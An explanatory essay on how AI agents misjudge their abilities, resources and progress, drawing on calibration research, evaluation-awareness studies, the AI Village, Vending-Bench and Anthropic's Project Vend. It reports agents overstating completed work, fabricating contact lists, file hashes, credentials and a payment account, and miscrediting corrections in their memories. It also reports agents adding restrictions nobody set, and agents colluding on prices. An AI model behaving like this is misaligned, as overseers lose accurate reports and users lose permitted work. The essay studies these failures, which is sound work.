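# How AI agents misjudge their own limits on long, open-ended tasks

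## What it means for an agent to misjudge its own limits

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. Suppose a university department gives an agent a browser, an email account and a week to "run a study" of how people choose a doctor. The agent writes a sensible protocol for forty half-hour interviews, held in person, with a gift card for each participant. A graduate student could carry out this protocol, but the agent can't because it has no body and no money for the gift cards.

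On many long tasks, agents keep working at something nobody could complete with the available tools, or stop halfway and announce that they have finished. A common explanation is that they lack accurate knowledge of their abilities, resources and progress. This is probably right for some failures, but there are two other possible explanations. The agent may not have been good enough at the task or, more worryingly, it may have known the truth and reported otherwise. Distinguishing between these explanations requires defining some terms.

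### Agents, harnesses and long tasks

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt. It describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. At each step, the harness assembles a prompt, the model responds with a command such as "open this page", and the harness runs the command and puts the result into the next prompt. The loop continues until the model signals that it is done or a stopping rule ends it.

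The department's agent can send email only because its harness includes an email tool, so its limits depend on both the model and the harness. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers in *The Horizon Gap* and repeatedly found that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. This makes it harder for a model to know its own limits, because it can't learn from its training data which tools it will have next month. It has to find out from the prompt or by trying.

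An agent's trajectory is the full record of its thoughts, actions and observations in one run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent that books flights may end its run by saying "Your flight has been booked" even though the airline's database holds no reservation.

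A long-horizon task is one that needs many dependent steps. Chen and colleagues point out that the horizon is a property of the task and differs from the amount of text a model can take in at once. A harness can carry a very long task through a short context by summarising as it goes, though the summaries may leave out important information. Researchers set different thresholds for "long", some in steps and others in hours. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses a measure it calls the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, given as the time a skilled human would need.

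The department's request is difficult because it is open-ended as well as long. Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state together with a criterion for checking it, such as "resolve this GitHub issue". "Run a study" has no such criterion, so the agent must choose the plan, the scope and when to stop. An agent that misjudges its own limits can get each of those choices wrong. On a narrow task, somebody else has already made them, so an agent could do very well on narrow tasks and still be very bad at judging for itself what a job requires.

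### What "situational awareness" covers

Researchers often describe such failures as a lack of situational awareness, though the term is broader than that. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) defines a situationally aware model as one that knows its identity and facts about itself, can draw inferences about its situation, and acts on that knowledge. Laine and colleagues built the best-known test of it in 2024, the Situational Awareness Dataset, with more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. In one question, the model must choose whether thoughtful replies to messages or personal charm and beauty would be the more viable way for it to persuade someone. A model could answer correctly and still book the room on the second floor, since nothing in the department's request prompts it to consider whether a plan is viable for it.

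Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is part of the broad sense. Models have a fair amount of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it tested. Earlier work reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that frontier models, when asked, can also sort transcripts into tests and real use well above chance.

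The narrow sense, an agent's accurate knowledge of its own abilities, resources and circumstances, is the one that matters for the department's study. Tekofsky's usage in *Research Robots* is close to this. Tekofsky watched a group of agents attempt a human-subjects study and concluded that they could not design an experiment that someone with their abilities could carry out. "Knowledge" here means only that the agent's statements and choices fit the facts about it, whether or not it is conscious.

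Being good at one of these does not make an agent good at another. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 15 cognitive functions and gave 36 people a shorter version. The median model beat the human groups on only one function, judging whether it was being tested, trained or deployed. Even the weakest human group outscored the median model by 18.1% on metacognition, which includes matching one's confidence to one's accuracy, and by 50.6% on self-awareness. The self-awareness figure is somewhat doubtful because two of the four functions could not be tested on humans, and on a third, recognising one's own writing, the researchers set the human score at 100% after a pilot. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, it is hard to explain away the finding that the median model was better than people at recognising a test and worse at judging what it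 knew.

Agents may not get better at judging their own limits as models improve. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares small and frontier models and finds no detectable effect of capability on self-knowledge. However, it tests models' knowledge of their own behavioural tendencies, such as sycophancy, and a larger pool of models might show a trend in what they report about themselves.

It is also unclear what tests of situational awareness measure. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated six studies of situational awareness in models released up to mid-2025. They judged the property "weakly implausible" on balance, but found that more generous scoring could reverse that verdict. They object that the studies do not separate calibration, memorisation, consistent behaviour and true self-modelling.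 For instance, scores on Laine and colleagues' dataset correlate moderately with scores on a test of general knowledge, so a high score may partly reflect how much a model knows in general. A claim that agents "lack situational awareness" is therefore not very informative without the specific fact that the agent got wrong.

### What an agent can get wrong about itself

Five such facts matter on long tasks. The most obvious is what resources the agent has. The department's agent, for example, assumed it had a body, a budget and a room. Another is the agent's chance of success, which is separate because an agent can know every tool it has and still overestimate how well it uses them. It might list its spreadsheet tool correctly but expect to analyse forty interviews without a mistake.

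A task is feasible if the available tools and information are enough to complete it, regardless of the agent's ability. If the department asks for a comparison with last year's interviews and the folder is empty, even the best researcher would fail. The right response is to report that the folder is empty. When a task is feasible but too hard for the agent, the right response may be to ask for help or hand it over.

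An agent can also misjudge its progress. It may believe it has coded thirty transcripts when it has coded twelve, or mistake a draft for the finished paper. According to Chen and colleagues, declaring a half-finished job done is a typical failure of long runs. Even an agent that knows exactly which steps remain may badly misjudge how long they will take or how much of the week has gone.

These errors contribute to one another. An agent that wrongly assumes it has a gift-card budget will overrate its chance of recruiting forty people, and correcting that assumption might be enough to correct the forecast. If the forecast is still too high afterward, the overestimate has another cause.

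### Overconfidence, calibration and discrimination

There are exact measures of how well an agent estimates its chance of success. Suppose two agents face the same ten tasks, and each would succeed at the first four and fail at the other six. Before starting, each agent states its probability of success for every task.

| Tasks | Result | Agent A's estimate | Agent B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
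| 1–4 | success | 95% | 40% |
| 5–7 | failure | 80% | 40% |
| 8–10 | failure | 60% | 40% |

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) measures overconfidence in its experiments as the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate. Agent A's estimates average 80% and it succeeds 40% of the time, so its overconfidence is 40 percentage points, while Agent B's is zero.

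Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks that succeed than to those that fail. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success got the higher estimate, with ties counting as half. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs here. Agent A orders all 24 correctly, for a perfect score of 1, while Agent B ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as chance.

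Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the tasks an agent rates at 80%, about 80% should succeed. A common summary is the expected calibration error. It groups the estimates by size, takes the gap between average estimate and success rate in each group, ignores the sign, and weights each gap by the group's share of the tasks. For Agent A that gives

0.4 × |1.00 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.80| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.60| = 0.44.

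Agent B scores 0, which is perfect calibration, even though it cannot tell its tasks apart. The other agent is badly calibrated despite ranking its tasks perfectly.

Which fault loses more money depends on whether the agent or a supervisor decides which tasks to accept. Suppose each success earns a dollar and each failure loses one, the same terms Barkan and colleagues offered models. A task with success probability p is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so it is worth accepting whenever p exceeds one half. If the agents decide, Agent A accepts all ten tasks and loses two dollars, while Agent B declines them all and breaks even. But a supervisor who had learned to reject tasks that Agent A rated below 90% would accept four tasks and earn four dollars, whereas no supervisor could get useful guidance from Agent B. Poor discrimination is harder to correct from outside than a constant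 bias, which is fairly easy to correct once somebody has measured it.

A single score can hide these differences. Li and colleagues measure a model's "knowledge boundary" as the share of questions on which its yes-or-no claim to know the answer matches the result. If the two agents said yes whenever they estimated their chance of success at above 50%, Agent A would score 40% and Agent B 60%, even though only Agent A's estimates help predict which tasks it can do.

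Agent A also slightly underestimated itself on the four tasks it could do, though the overall average hid this. Real agents underestimate themselves too, though less often than they overestimate themselves. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would solve each of 100 programming tasks. On the tasks that failed, 62% of the estimates were 70% or higher. On the tasks that succeeded, 11% of the estimates were below 30%. Three quarters of the way through its runs, Claude Opus 4.5 put the chance of success at 17% on average, when the true rate was 27%. An agent that wrongly doubts itself may abandon work that was going well or call for a human it does not need, which is usually less harmful than a confident failure.

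### Could not, misjudged, or misreported

At the end of the week, the department's agent sends a report analysing forty interviews, none of which took place. There are three possible explanations. The first is that the agent was unable to hold interviews, and perhaps could not have run a decent online survey either. It need not have misjudged its abilities in that case, since it may have expected to fail and tried because somebody told it to. The second is that it misjudged the situation, either by believing the interviews were possible or by later mistaking its own sample transcripts for real ones. The third is that it knew the facts and reported something else.

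*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the same possible explanations for errors in general. Models often appear confidently wrong, which suggests that they lack "meta-awareness" of the extent of their knowledge. But such errors could also come from training that rewards confident claims, or from deliberate deception.

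The easiest evidence to collect is a forecast the agent makes before it starts work. An agent that fails after giving itself a 5% chance lacked ability but judged itself well, while one that fails after giving itself 90% either misjudged its ability or bluffed. A bluff should show when the agent has something to lose. Barkan and colleagues found that models' estimates were too high, but that their decisions to take or refuse work were roughly rational given those estimates, which suggests the error was sincere.

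A stronger test is to tell the agent the fact it missed, for example that it has no body and no budget. If it then switches to an email survey and completes it, misjudgement caused the original failure. If it switches but does the survey badly, it lacked the ability. It may also acknowledge the point and keep planning interviews. Researchers use the term "recognition-action gap" for the difference between how often agents identify an obstacle and how often they then act correctly on it, and better self-knowledge alone would not close this gap.

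The evidence for misreporting is in the agent's trajectory. An agent overclaims when it reports work that its trajectory shows it did not do, but this alone does not prove that the agent knew its report was false. Harnesses trim old steps to save space, so the trajectory may include an error message that the model could no longer see when it wrote the report. The case for misreporting is much stronger if the model could still see the evidence against its claim, and stronger still if the agent admits the failure when there is no penalty for doing so.

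The absence of such an admission is weaker evidence about what the agent knew, because a model may register something without writing it down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* deals with models that recognise a test and never mention it. Similarly, an agent that never wrote "there were no interviews" might still have represented that fact internally, and only tools such as the probes in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* could begin to show it.

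More than one reading of a case can be true at once, and nearly every case involves some lack of ability, because an agent that could have done the task would have had little to be overconfident about. The best way to measure the effect of misjudgement is to compare the agent with an imagined one that has the same ability but knows its limits. Given the department's request, the imagined agent would have run a small survey by email or asked for a person who could sit in the room.

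## Agents pursuing open-ended goals in the AI Village experiment

In September 2025, six real agents planned a study very similar to the department's fictional one on how people choose a doctor. They belonged to the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do, gives agents broad goals and lets the public watch. Because the goals are open-ended, any misjudgement the agents make about themselves has many chances to become visible.

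### How the Village works

According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, AI Digest gave 16 goals to 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek between April and December 2025. The goals included raising money for charity, selling merchandise and reducing global poverty. Each goal took 20 to 80 hours of running time, spread over one to four weeks. Every agent had its own Linux computer, full internet access, a Google account for email and documents, and a group chat with the other agents.

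Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, explains that each prompt includes the agent's notes and the latest messages and actions, and that the agent receives a new screenshot after each action on its computer. After every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to write down whatever it wants to keep, then starts a new session containing only those notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. Three weeks into a goal, an agent therefore knows most of its past through notes it has written and rewritten. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the Village as an outside observer and found that these notes tend to lose the agent's doubts but keep its conclusions.

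At first, anyone could post in the chat and help or distract the agents. AI Digest closed the chat to the public in the summer of 2025. Its staff now send a message to start each goal and perhaps one to four more during the week. These messages are useful as evidence because staff often use them to correct the agents' factual errors, and the logs record what the agents did next.

### The human-subjects study

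The agents' goal was to design, run and write up an experiment on people within two weeks. The agents were OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4. They decided to study how much people trust AI recommendations.

Claude Opus 4.1 planned an experiment with 126 participants and 90 conditions. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes a 3×3×2 factorial design, in which the agents planned to vary three features, two with three versions and one with two, giving 18 combinations. Five scenarios for each combination would make 90 variations of the material, so the "90 conditions" were probably 18 conditions in five settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised this day-by-day account, which may contain mistakes.

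Claude Sonnet 3.7 then added rooms, human experimenters and time slots, none of which existed. GPT-5 wrote its own survey, which promised payment and referred to an ethics review board, but never showed it to anyone. Tekofsky thought the design itself was good. A university laboratory with some money could have run it.

After the agents had spent four days planning, one of the organisers told them to stop writing up software bugs, pick something they could do with a computer and the internet, and start doing it. The organisers were also worried that members of the public would believe the agents' promises. They suggested a design without payment or ethics approval, and reminded the agents that they could recruit through Twitter, email and human helpers. A few days later, an organiser pointed out that the agents couldn't promise confidentiality either, since everything in the Village is public.

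The agents switched to an online survey. Three of them made Google Forms, but the links did not work for the others, so Claude Opus 4.1 built the survey in Typeform. The free version allowed only ten responses, so AI Digest paid for an upgrade. The agents then struggled to recruit participants. Twitter had suspended some of their accounts, Reddit blocked them, and Discord asked them to solve CAPTCHAs. o3 tried to open an account on Hacker News but forgot to confirm that it was not a robot, and spent an hour waiting for a confirmation email. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent a large batch of emails, mostly to addresses it had made up, and then posted on Twitter. The survey received responses from 39 people.

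On the last day, Claude Opus 4.1 exported the survey responses and found no data on experimental conditions. The survey had asked for the last digit of each participant's birth year, which the agents had meant to use to sort people into groups. Nobody had built the sorting step, so there were no groups to compare.

### Misjudged abilities or a forgotten goal

Tekofsky attributed the result to the agents' poor grasp of their own abilities. In a later interview, *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, she said that agents tend to do what a human in their position would do, and that the organisers sometimes have to remind them that they have no bodies or money.

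The first four days of the study fit this well. After the organisers corrected them, the agents gave up the rooms and the payments and ran a real online survey. They had been able to do this all along, so misjudgement had led them to plan something else. However, the organisers supplied the missing facts and also suggested where to look for participants, and Tekofsky reports that these suggestions worked best. It is therefore hard to say how well the agents would have done if somebody had told them only that they had no budget.

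The missing condition needs a different explanation, because sorting people by a digit requires neither a body nor money, and the agents already had a paid account with the survey software. Tekofsky mentions the possibility that the agents lost track of their goal while cutting the study down and merged a recruitment form with the experiment. If so, they misjudged their progress by mistaking a questionnaire for an experiment.

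The timing supports this, since none of the six agents noticed the problem until the data came out on the last day. Claude Opus 4.1 even seemed to have forgotten that it had written the survey itself. The harness would have made forgetting easier, because any detail an agent leaves out of its notes is missing from its prompt in the next session. The agents may also have lacked the skill to build the sorting step, although neither Tekofsky nor AI Digest describes a failed attempt, which one would expect in that case.

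However, the agents had not cut the study down very far. According to AI Digest, they still expected to analyse 18 conditions at the end, which would have left about two of the 39 people in each. A factorial analysis can pool conditions, so a comparison between two versions of one feature would have had 13 to 20 people per version. This isn't hopeless, but an experiment with two conditions would have been much simpler to build and would have made better use of 39 people. The agents would have needed a realistic idea of how many people they could recruit to choose that design, but they kept to a target of 126 while one website after another rejected them.

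Tekofsky's conclusion explains the original design and probably the size of the revised one, but not the missing condition. She adds that students running their first experiment often make similar mistakes. Students do often plan overambitious experiments or get a control wrong, but they would normally notice that they had no laboratory.

### A contact list that never existed

An earlier goal led to a false belief that was much harder to correct. In May 2025, the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* reports that o3 took charge of finding a venue, invented a budget, and sent one email to a venue in 26 days.

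When a library didn't answer their emails, the agents decided that they had to phone, which none of them could do. Claude Opus 4 realised that it couldn't make the call, Claude Sonnet 3.7 asked the organisers to make it, and o3 insisted that it was handling it. All three had much the same tools, so they responded differently because of what each thought it could do.

Then o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up a mailing list of 93 people that didn't exist. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with a suitable name. All four agents then tried for four days to recover the missing contacts, even though several people in the chat repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the Village's help desk. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate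 it with 100 people in person* (2025), o3 also reported SHA-256 hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files, for files that didn't exist. An organiser finally explained that one agent had probably hallucinated the lost sign-ups and the others had copied them into their memories. Every agent spent more than eight hours on the search.

Tekofsky later investigated the source of o3's fabrications. In a separate copy of the Village, she asked models with no memories to open a Twitter account. The Claude models refused or got stuck at a CAPTCHA, while GPT-5 kept trying. o3 admitted that it couldn't open an account, but then made up a username and password that it said it would report. In o3's older records, Tekofsky found that it would make up placeholder data, forget having done so, and then find reasons to believe it. Tekofsky's interview describes this as self-deception rather than lying,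 at least as far as an observer can tell.

The other agents trusted a colleague and then their own notes, even when people in a position to know said otherwise. They had not overrated their own abilities. In the human-subjects study, a few messages from the organisers were enough to change the plan, perhaps because those messages asked for a new plan and did not contradict anything the agents thought they remembered. Kozobarich describes another case, in which agents spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated and then treated the organisers' correction as gaslighting. The agents took the record of the search in their logs as a sign that the document had existed.

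### Gemini 2.5 Pro's broken buttons

o3 credited itself with things it didn't have. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a working computer and believed that it was broken. During a competition to sell merchandise in the summer of 2025, it spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded each miss in its memory as a fault in the software, so that it expected the next miss to be a fault as well. Eventually it decided that it was trapped and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". The organisers had to fix its computer and talk it round.

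An agent that blames its tools for its own mistakes will tend to give up too early. In a later competition to complete computer games, Gemini tried about twenty and declared every one of them broken, including an idle game, a type of game that hardly requires the player to do anything. (o3 spent the same week scrolling through its browser history in search of a spreadsheet, according to AI Digest.)

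Kozobarich and Horwitz, who describe themselves as enthusiasts rather than scientists, report in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that Gemini also convinced Claude agents that the environment was faulty, so they stopped attempting tasks they were capable of. o3 spent nearly all of the human-subjects study on a list of 26 supposed bugs. The worst was that Google Drive links stopped working after six uses, but Tekofsky thinks the agents were probably garbling the links when they shortened their notes.

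By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro believed that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) reports that Gemini spent a week investigating this and completed no games, while other agents in its group finished sixteen classic text adventures. AI Digest then made "Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!" the goal for the whole Village. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that the other agents urged Gemini to test its theory before changing any settings. Gemini ran a simple network request and a simulated software installation. Both worked, and it formally withdrew the theory.

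According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, this change of mind took nine minutes, and the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later. Gemini began to accept the Village's goals again but was no better at them than before. It kept misclicking, and it now attributed its troubles to bugs instead of an adversary.

This is the closest the Village comes to an experiment on what happens when an agent's false belief is corrected. The belief had stopped Gemini from trying, but it did not cause Gemini's failures when it did try. The correction was only partial, because Gemini still blamed the computer. Had it understood that it was bad at clicking, it might have found a way to work without the mouse or asked for help with clicking. Binksmith mentions that the harness already includes a reminder for Gemini agents to look up a button's coordinates before they click on it, so pointing out the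 difficulty does not seem to be enough to fix it.

### Judging when the work is done

Some of the Village's failures involved agents misjudging when a task was finished. Kozobarich argues that agents with open-ended goals have no reliable sign that they have finished, so they make up their own. These can lead them to continue long after the work has stopped being useful, or to stop before it is any good.

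Her example of carrying on too long began with a tool that let the agents call on human helpers. Asked to think of uses for it, Claude Opus 4 proposed a work of art visible from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a fairly sensible scavenger hunt. The others then added time capsules around the world, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a schedule across 24 time zones, while o3 began designing the data flows. All this took five minutes. Each addition made sense given the ones before it, but none of the agents compared the whole plan with what they could do. The 90 conditions of the human-subjects study may well have come about in the same way, since GPT-5 proposed the plan, the other agents agreed, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 then enlarged it.

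After several sessions with technical trouble, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. AI Digest eventually added an automatic nudge for idle agents. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed over 50 tests in a benchmarking goal when it had done only a fraction of them. One Claude agent playing mahjong praised its own moves and described the resulting board, although it never matched a tile. The harness returned a new screenshot after each action, so the agent could see the actual board throughout. It was not checking its beliefs against the screenshots, so better knowledge of its tools would not have helped.

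Village agents also sent false claims to outsiders. AI Digest searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs that such claims were lies rather than honest mistakes.

### Newer models and the goals of 2026

The agents of late 2025 performed much better than those of the spring. Tekofsky reports that o3 regularly claimed to have a phone or a budget that didn't exist and dropped its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, while GPT-5.2 had done none of these things. Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks that would have made Gemini 2.5 Pro despair. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 games in a chess tournament and produced 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 8 of each. These counts mainly show that newer models work faster and more reliably. The GPT-5.2 observation is more directly relevant to self-knowledge, but it concerns a single agent.

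Some of the improvement came from the organisers. They changed the prompt to tell agents to do things and not just pretend to, and according to Tekofsky's interview, this reduced the play-acting. They also removed o3 after it had spread false information for months, and Grok 4 because it couldn't use the tools. Removing the most confused agents makes the group look better on average even if no model has improved.

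The newer agents also made new mistakes about their circumstances. They mistook themselves for humans with bodies less often, but more often assumed that they were in a test or a simulation. During the chess tournament, Gemini 3 Pro noticed that its computer was slow and concluded that a tired human was pressing the buttons for it. It then used the tool for requesting human help to ask this person to have a cup of coffee. On another occasion, an organiser told the agents that their "bugs" were mostly their own errors. Gemini 3 Pro reasonably asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce them, and the volunteer couldn't. Kozobarich and Horwitz found that Gemini then wrote in its memory that it had disproved the bugs by its own careful testing, and didn't mention the organiser.

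In 2026 AI Digest repeated two of the goals from the previous year with newer models.

| Goal | Result in 2025 | Result in 2026 | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | about $2,000 | $510 | The public could no longer join the chat, and fewer people were following |
| Organise an event | 23 attendees | 15 attendees, after more than 70 sign-ups | The agents had an experienced human organiser and a $1,000 budget |

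The newer agents' lower fundraising totals are a poor guide to how well they performed. Tekofsky (2026) points out in *More capable AI, less money raised* that most of the money in 2025 came from people who were watching the agents, and that an AI fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty a year later. The 2026 agents also produced more, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

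The agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, who were unlikely to donate. On one blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) adds that the agents discovered that their benchmark was eight times higher than they had thought. Kozobarich watched them put more work into proving that their donation links were genuine than into finding donors. This is partly explained by the rules they had by then against contacting strangers. Even so, they seem to have treated the work they could easily do as the work the goal required.

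The June 2026 event can't show whether newer agents would still invent a budget, because the agents had been given one, along with a person who could visit the venue, sign the rental agreement and buy the food. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) contains some signs of better planning. Claude Opus 4.8 told the guests that the agents had designed everything to work on paper and with fallbacks, partly because they couldn't see the room. That was a real limit and a sensible way to handle it, although Claude gave this explanation after the fact.

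At the same event, though, a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera and asked what it was. Three agents answered confidently and incorrectly. Gemini 3.5 Flash said it was a utility knife, GPT-5.5 said cloth or a strap, and Claude Opus 4.8 said a blank white rectangle. An agent can evidently take its poor vision into account during a week of planning and still fail to do so when answering a direct question.

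According to Binksmith, Village agents also often overestimated how much their messages would be worth to the recipients, so they now need permission before they contact people. By the summer of 2026, some agents were making the opposite mistake and believing in restrictions they didn't have. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 impose stricter limits on themselves than their prompts do. One of them, Luna, had the goal of reaching out to other agents but filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone.

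The most recent agents differ considerably. In late August 2026, AI Digest recorded Claude Opus 5 withdrawing six faulty "disproofs" it had announced. AI Digest's profile *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes that agent, which joined in March, as the one most likely to report a victory a little early. Both descriptions come from summaries of the Village's logs, and another model wrote at least the profile.

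### How far the evidence goes

Tekofsky calls the Village's episodes existence proofs. They show that agents can fail in these ways over days of work, but not how often they do or what caused any particular failure.

Each model in the Village runs as a single copy with a single memory, which makes it hard to separate the model's general tendencies from the effects of that copy's history. Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief that the software was broken grew out of its own notes, and a fresh copy with a luckier first week might never have formed it. Tekofsky's Twitter test helps because o3 had an empty memory. It still made up an account, so its habit of making things up did not depend on months in the Village.

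The agents also affect one another. Without o3, the others would not have lost eight hours to the contact list. Agents can also help each other. In the games competition, some scored higher by copying another agent's choice of game, while agents without a shared chat stuck with the first game they found. AI Digest has given a few of the goals to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole Village. This suggests that working in a group is not the main obstacle to getting things done, but it doesn't show whether a lone agent would hold the same false beliefs.

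Most of the agents work by looking at a screen and clicking, which early-2025 models did badly. Many failures that look like poor judgement may start with a missed button, and the same agents would probably do better with text commands. The rest of the harness is a smaller concern. AI Digest ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 for four months in a harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and noticed no major difference in competence. But Opus 4.5 was one of the stronger models, so this result is weak evidence about how Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done with better tools.

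The experiment also has no control group. The prompts, running hours, mix of agents and level of public interest all changed between 2025 and 2026, and the organisers are most likely to step in when something has gone wrong. The written accounts come from project staff and devoted viewers, who naturally choose memorable stories. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that the reasoning displayed for the Gemini models is a smaller model's paraphrase rather than the models' own text.

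The Village reports describe what agents did but not how likely the agents thought they were to succeed beforehand. Researchers therefore can't use the reports to calculate overconfidence or discrimination, meaning how well agents' estimates separate the tasks they complete from the tasks they fail. They could more easily count how often each agent plans around resources it doesn't have and how often a correction lasts, because AI Digest has opened more than a year of trajectories to researchers.

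## Trials in which agents run a business or a research project

Running a business is an open-ended task with a measurable result. The organisers tell an agent to make money and let it choose how, and the final balance shows how well its method worked. The balance also reflects overcommitment, since an agent loses money on stock it orders but can't sell. The AI Village's merchandise and charity goals also produced dollar totals, but those depended partly on how many people were watching. In a simulated business, researchers can give several models the same market and run each model more than once.

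*AutoVend* (2026), one of the newer vending benchmarks, points out that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Two agents can lose the same amount of money, one because it overrated itself and the other because it ignored its own good analysis. Researchers have to read the trajectories to tell these cases apart, since most of the trials have too few runs to do so statistically.

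### Simulated vending machines

Backlund and Petersson (2025), founders of the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, designed *Vending-Bench* to test whether agents can keep a simple job going for a long time. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers on the web, orders by email, and instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to fill the machine and collect the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs, and one person did the same job through a chat interface for comparison.

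Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with $2,218 in cash and stock on average, against $844 for the human. But only three of its five runs made any gain, and in one run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that collapsed.

Most collapses began in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they could still come later in the day. When the agent told its helper to fill the machine, the helper reported an error because the goods weren't there. A person would have waited a few hours, but the agents looked for a more serious problem. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also misread the rules and thought ten days without sales would end the business. It declared the business closed, found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report the charge to the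 FBI as theft. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

These agents were wrong about the state of the business and failed to check it, but they hadn't overrated their skill at running a vending machine. Lack of ability is a weak explanation for the stronger models' failures, because the same models could do the job in other runs. One run of Gemini 2.0 Flash is close to a natural test of this. The agent announced that the business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Then it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to fill the machine, so it had the machine filled and made some sales.

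Backlund and Petersson also asked whether the agents failed because their memory was full. Each agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, plus whatever it looked up in its notes. Across nine models, the day the memory filled up had almost no correlation with the day sales stopped (0.17). This shows that a growing prompt was not the main problem, but it doesn't rule out forgetting, since a full memory keeps losing its oldest messages. GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token memory than with a 10,000-token one, which is better evidence against forgetting, though the model is weak and had only five runs per setting.

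The second version is harder. It covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delivery problems, but the score is still an average of only five runs (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with about 75 for typical tasks in two well-known coding benchmarks, according to a chart from a 2026 conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026). Another chart from the talk shows Claude Opus 4.7 with the highest final balance, followed by GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

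In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in which Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. An agent that often abandoned its machine in the first few weeks would be unlikely to average that much, so early collapses have probably become rare for the best models. The article also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, but this misconduct is unrelated to misjudging its own abilities.

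### A real shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic argued that the economic value of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human help. In early 2025, it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes part of the prompt, in which Claudius is told that it owns a vending machine, should generate profits, and will go bankrupt if its balance falls below zero.

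Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the shopkeeping agent Claudius, although it was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI's Operational Failures*, Claudius repeatedly set the wrong prices, invented a Venmo account for payments, and ordered tungsten cubes that it sold at a loss. Employees talked it into many of these sales for fun.

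On 1 April, Claudius insisted that it could deliver products in person, wearing a blazer. When employees reminded it that it had no body or clothes, it sent alarmed messages to security. Later that day it noticed that it was April Fools' Day, made up a meeting with security that explained the confusion, and went back to normal.

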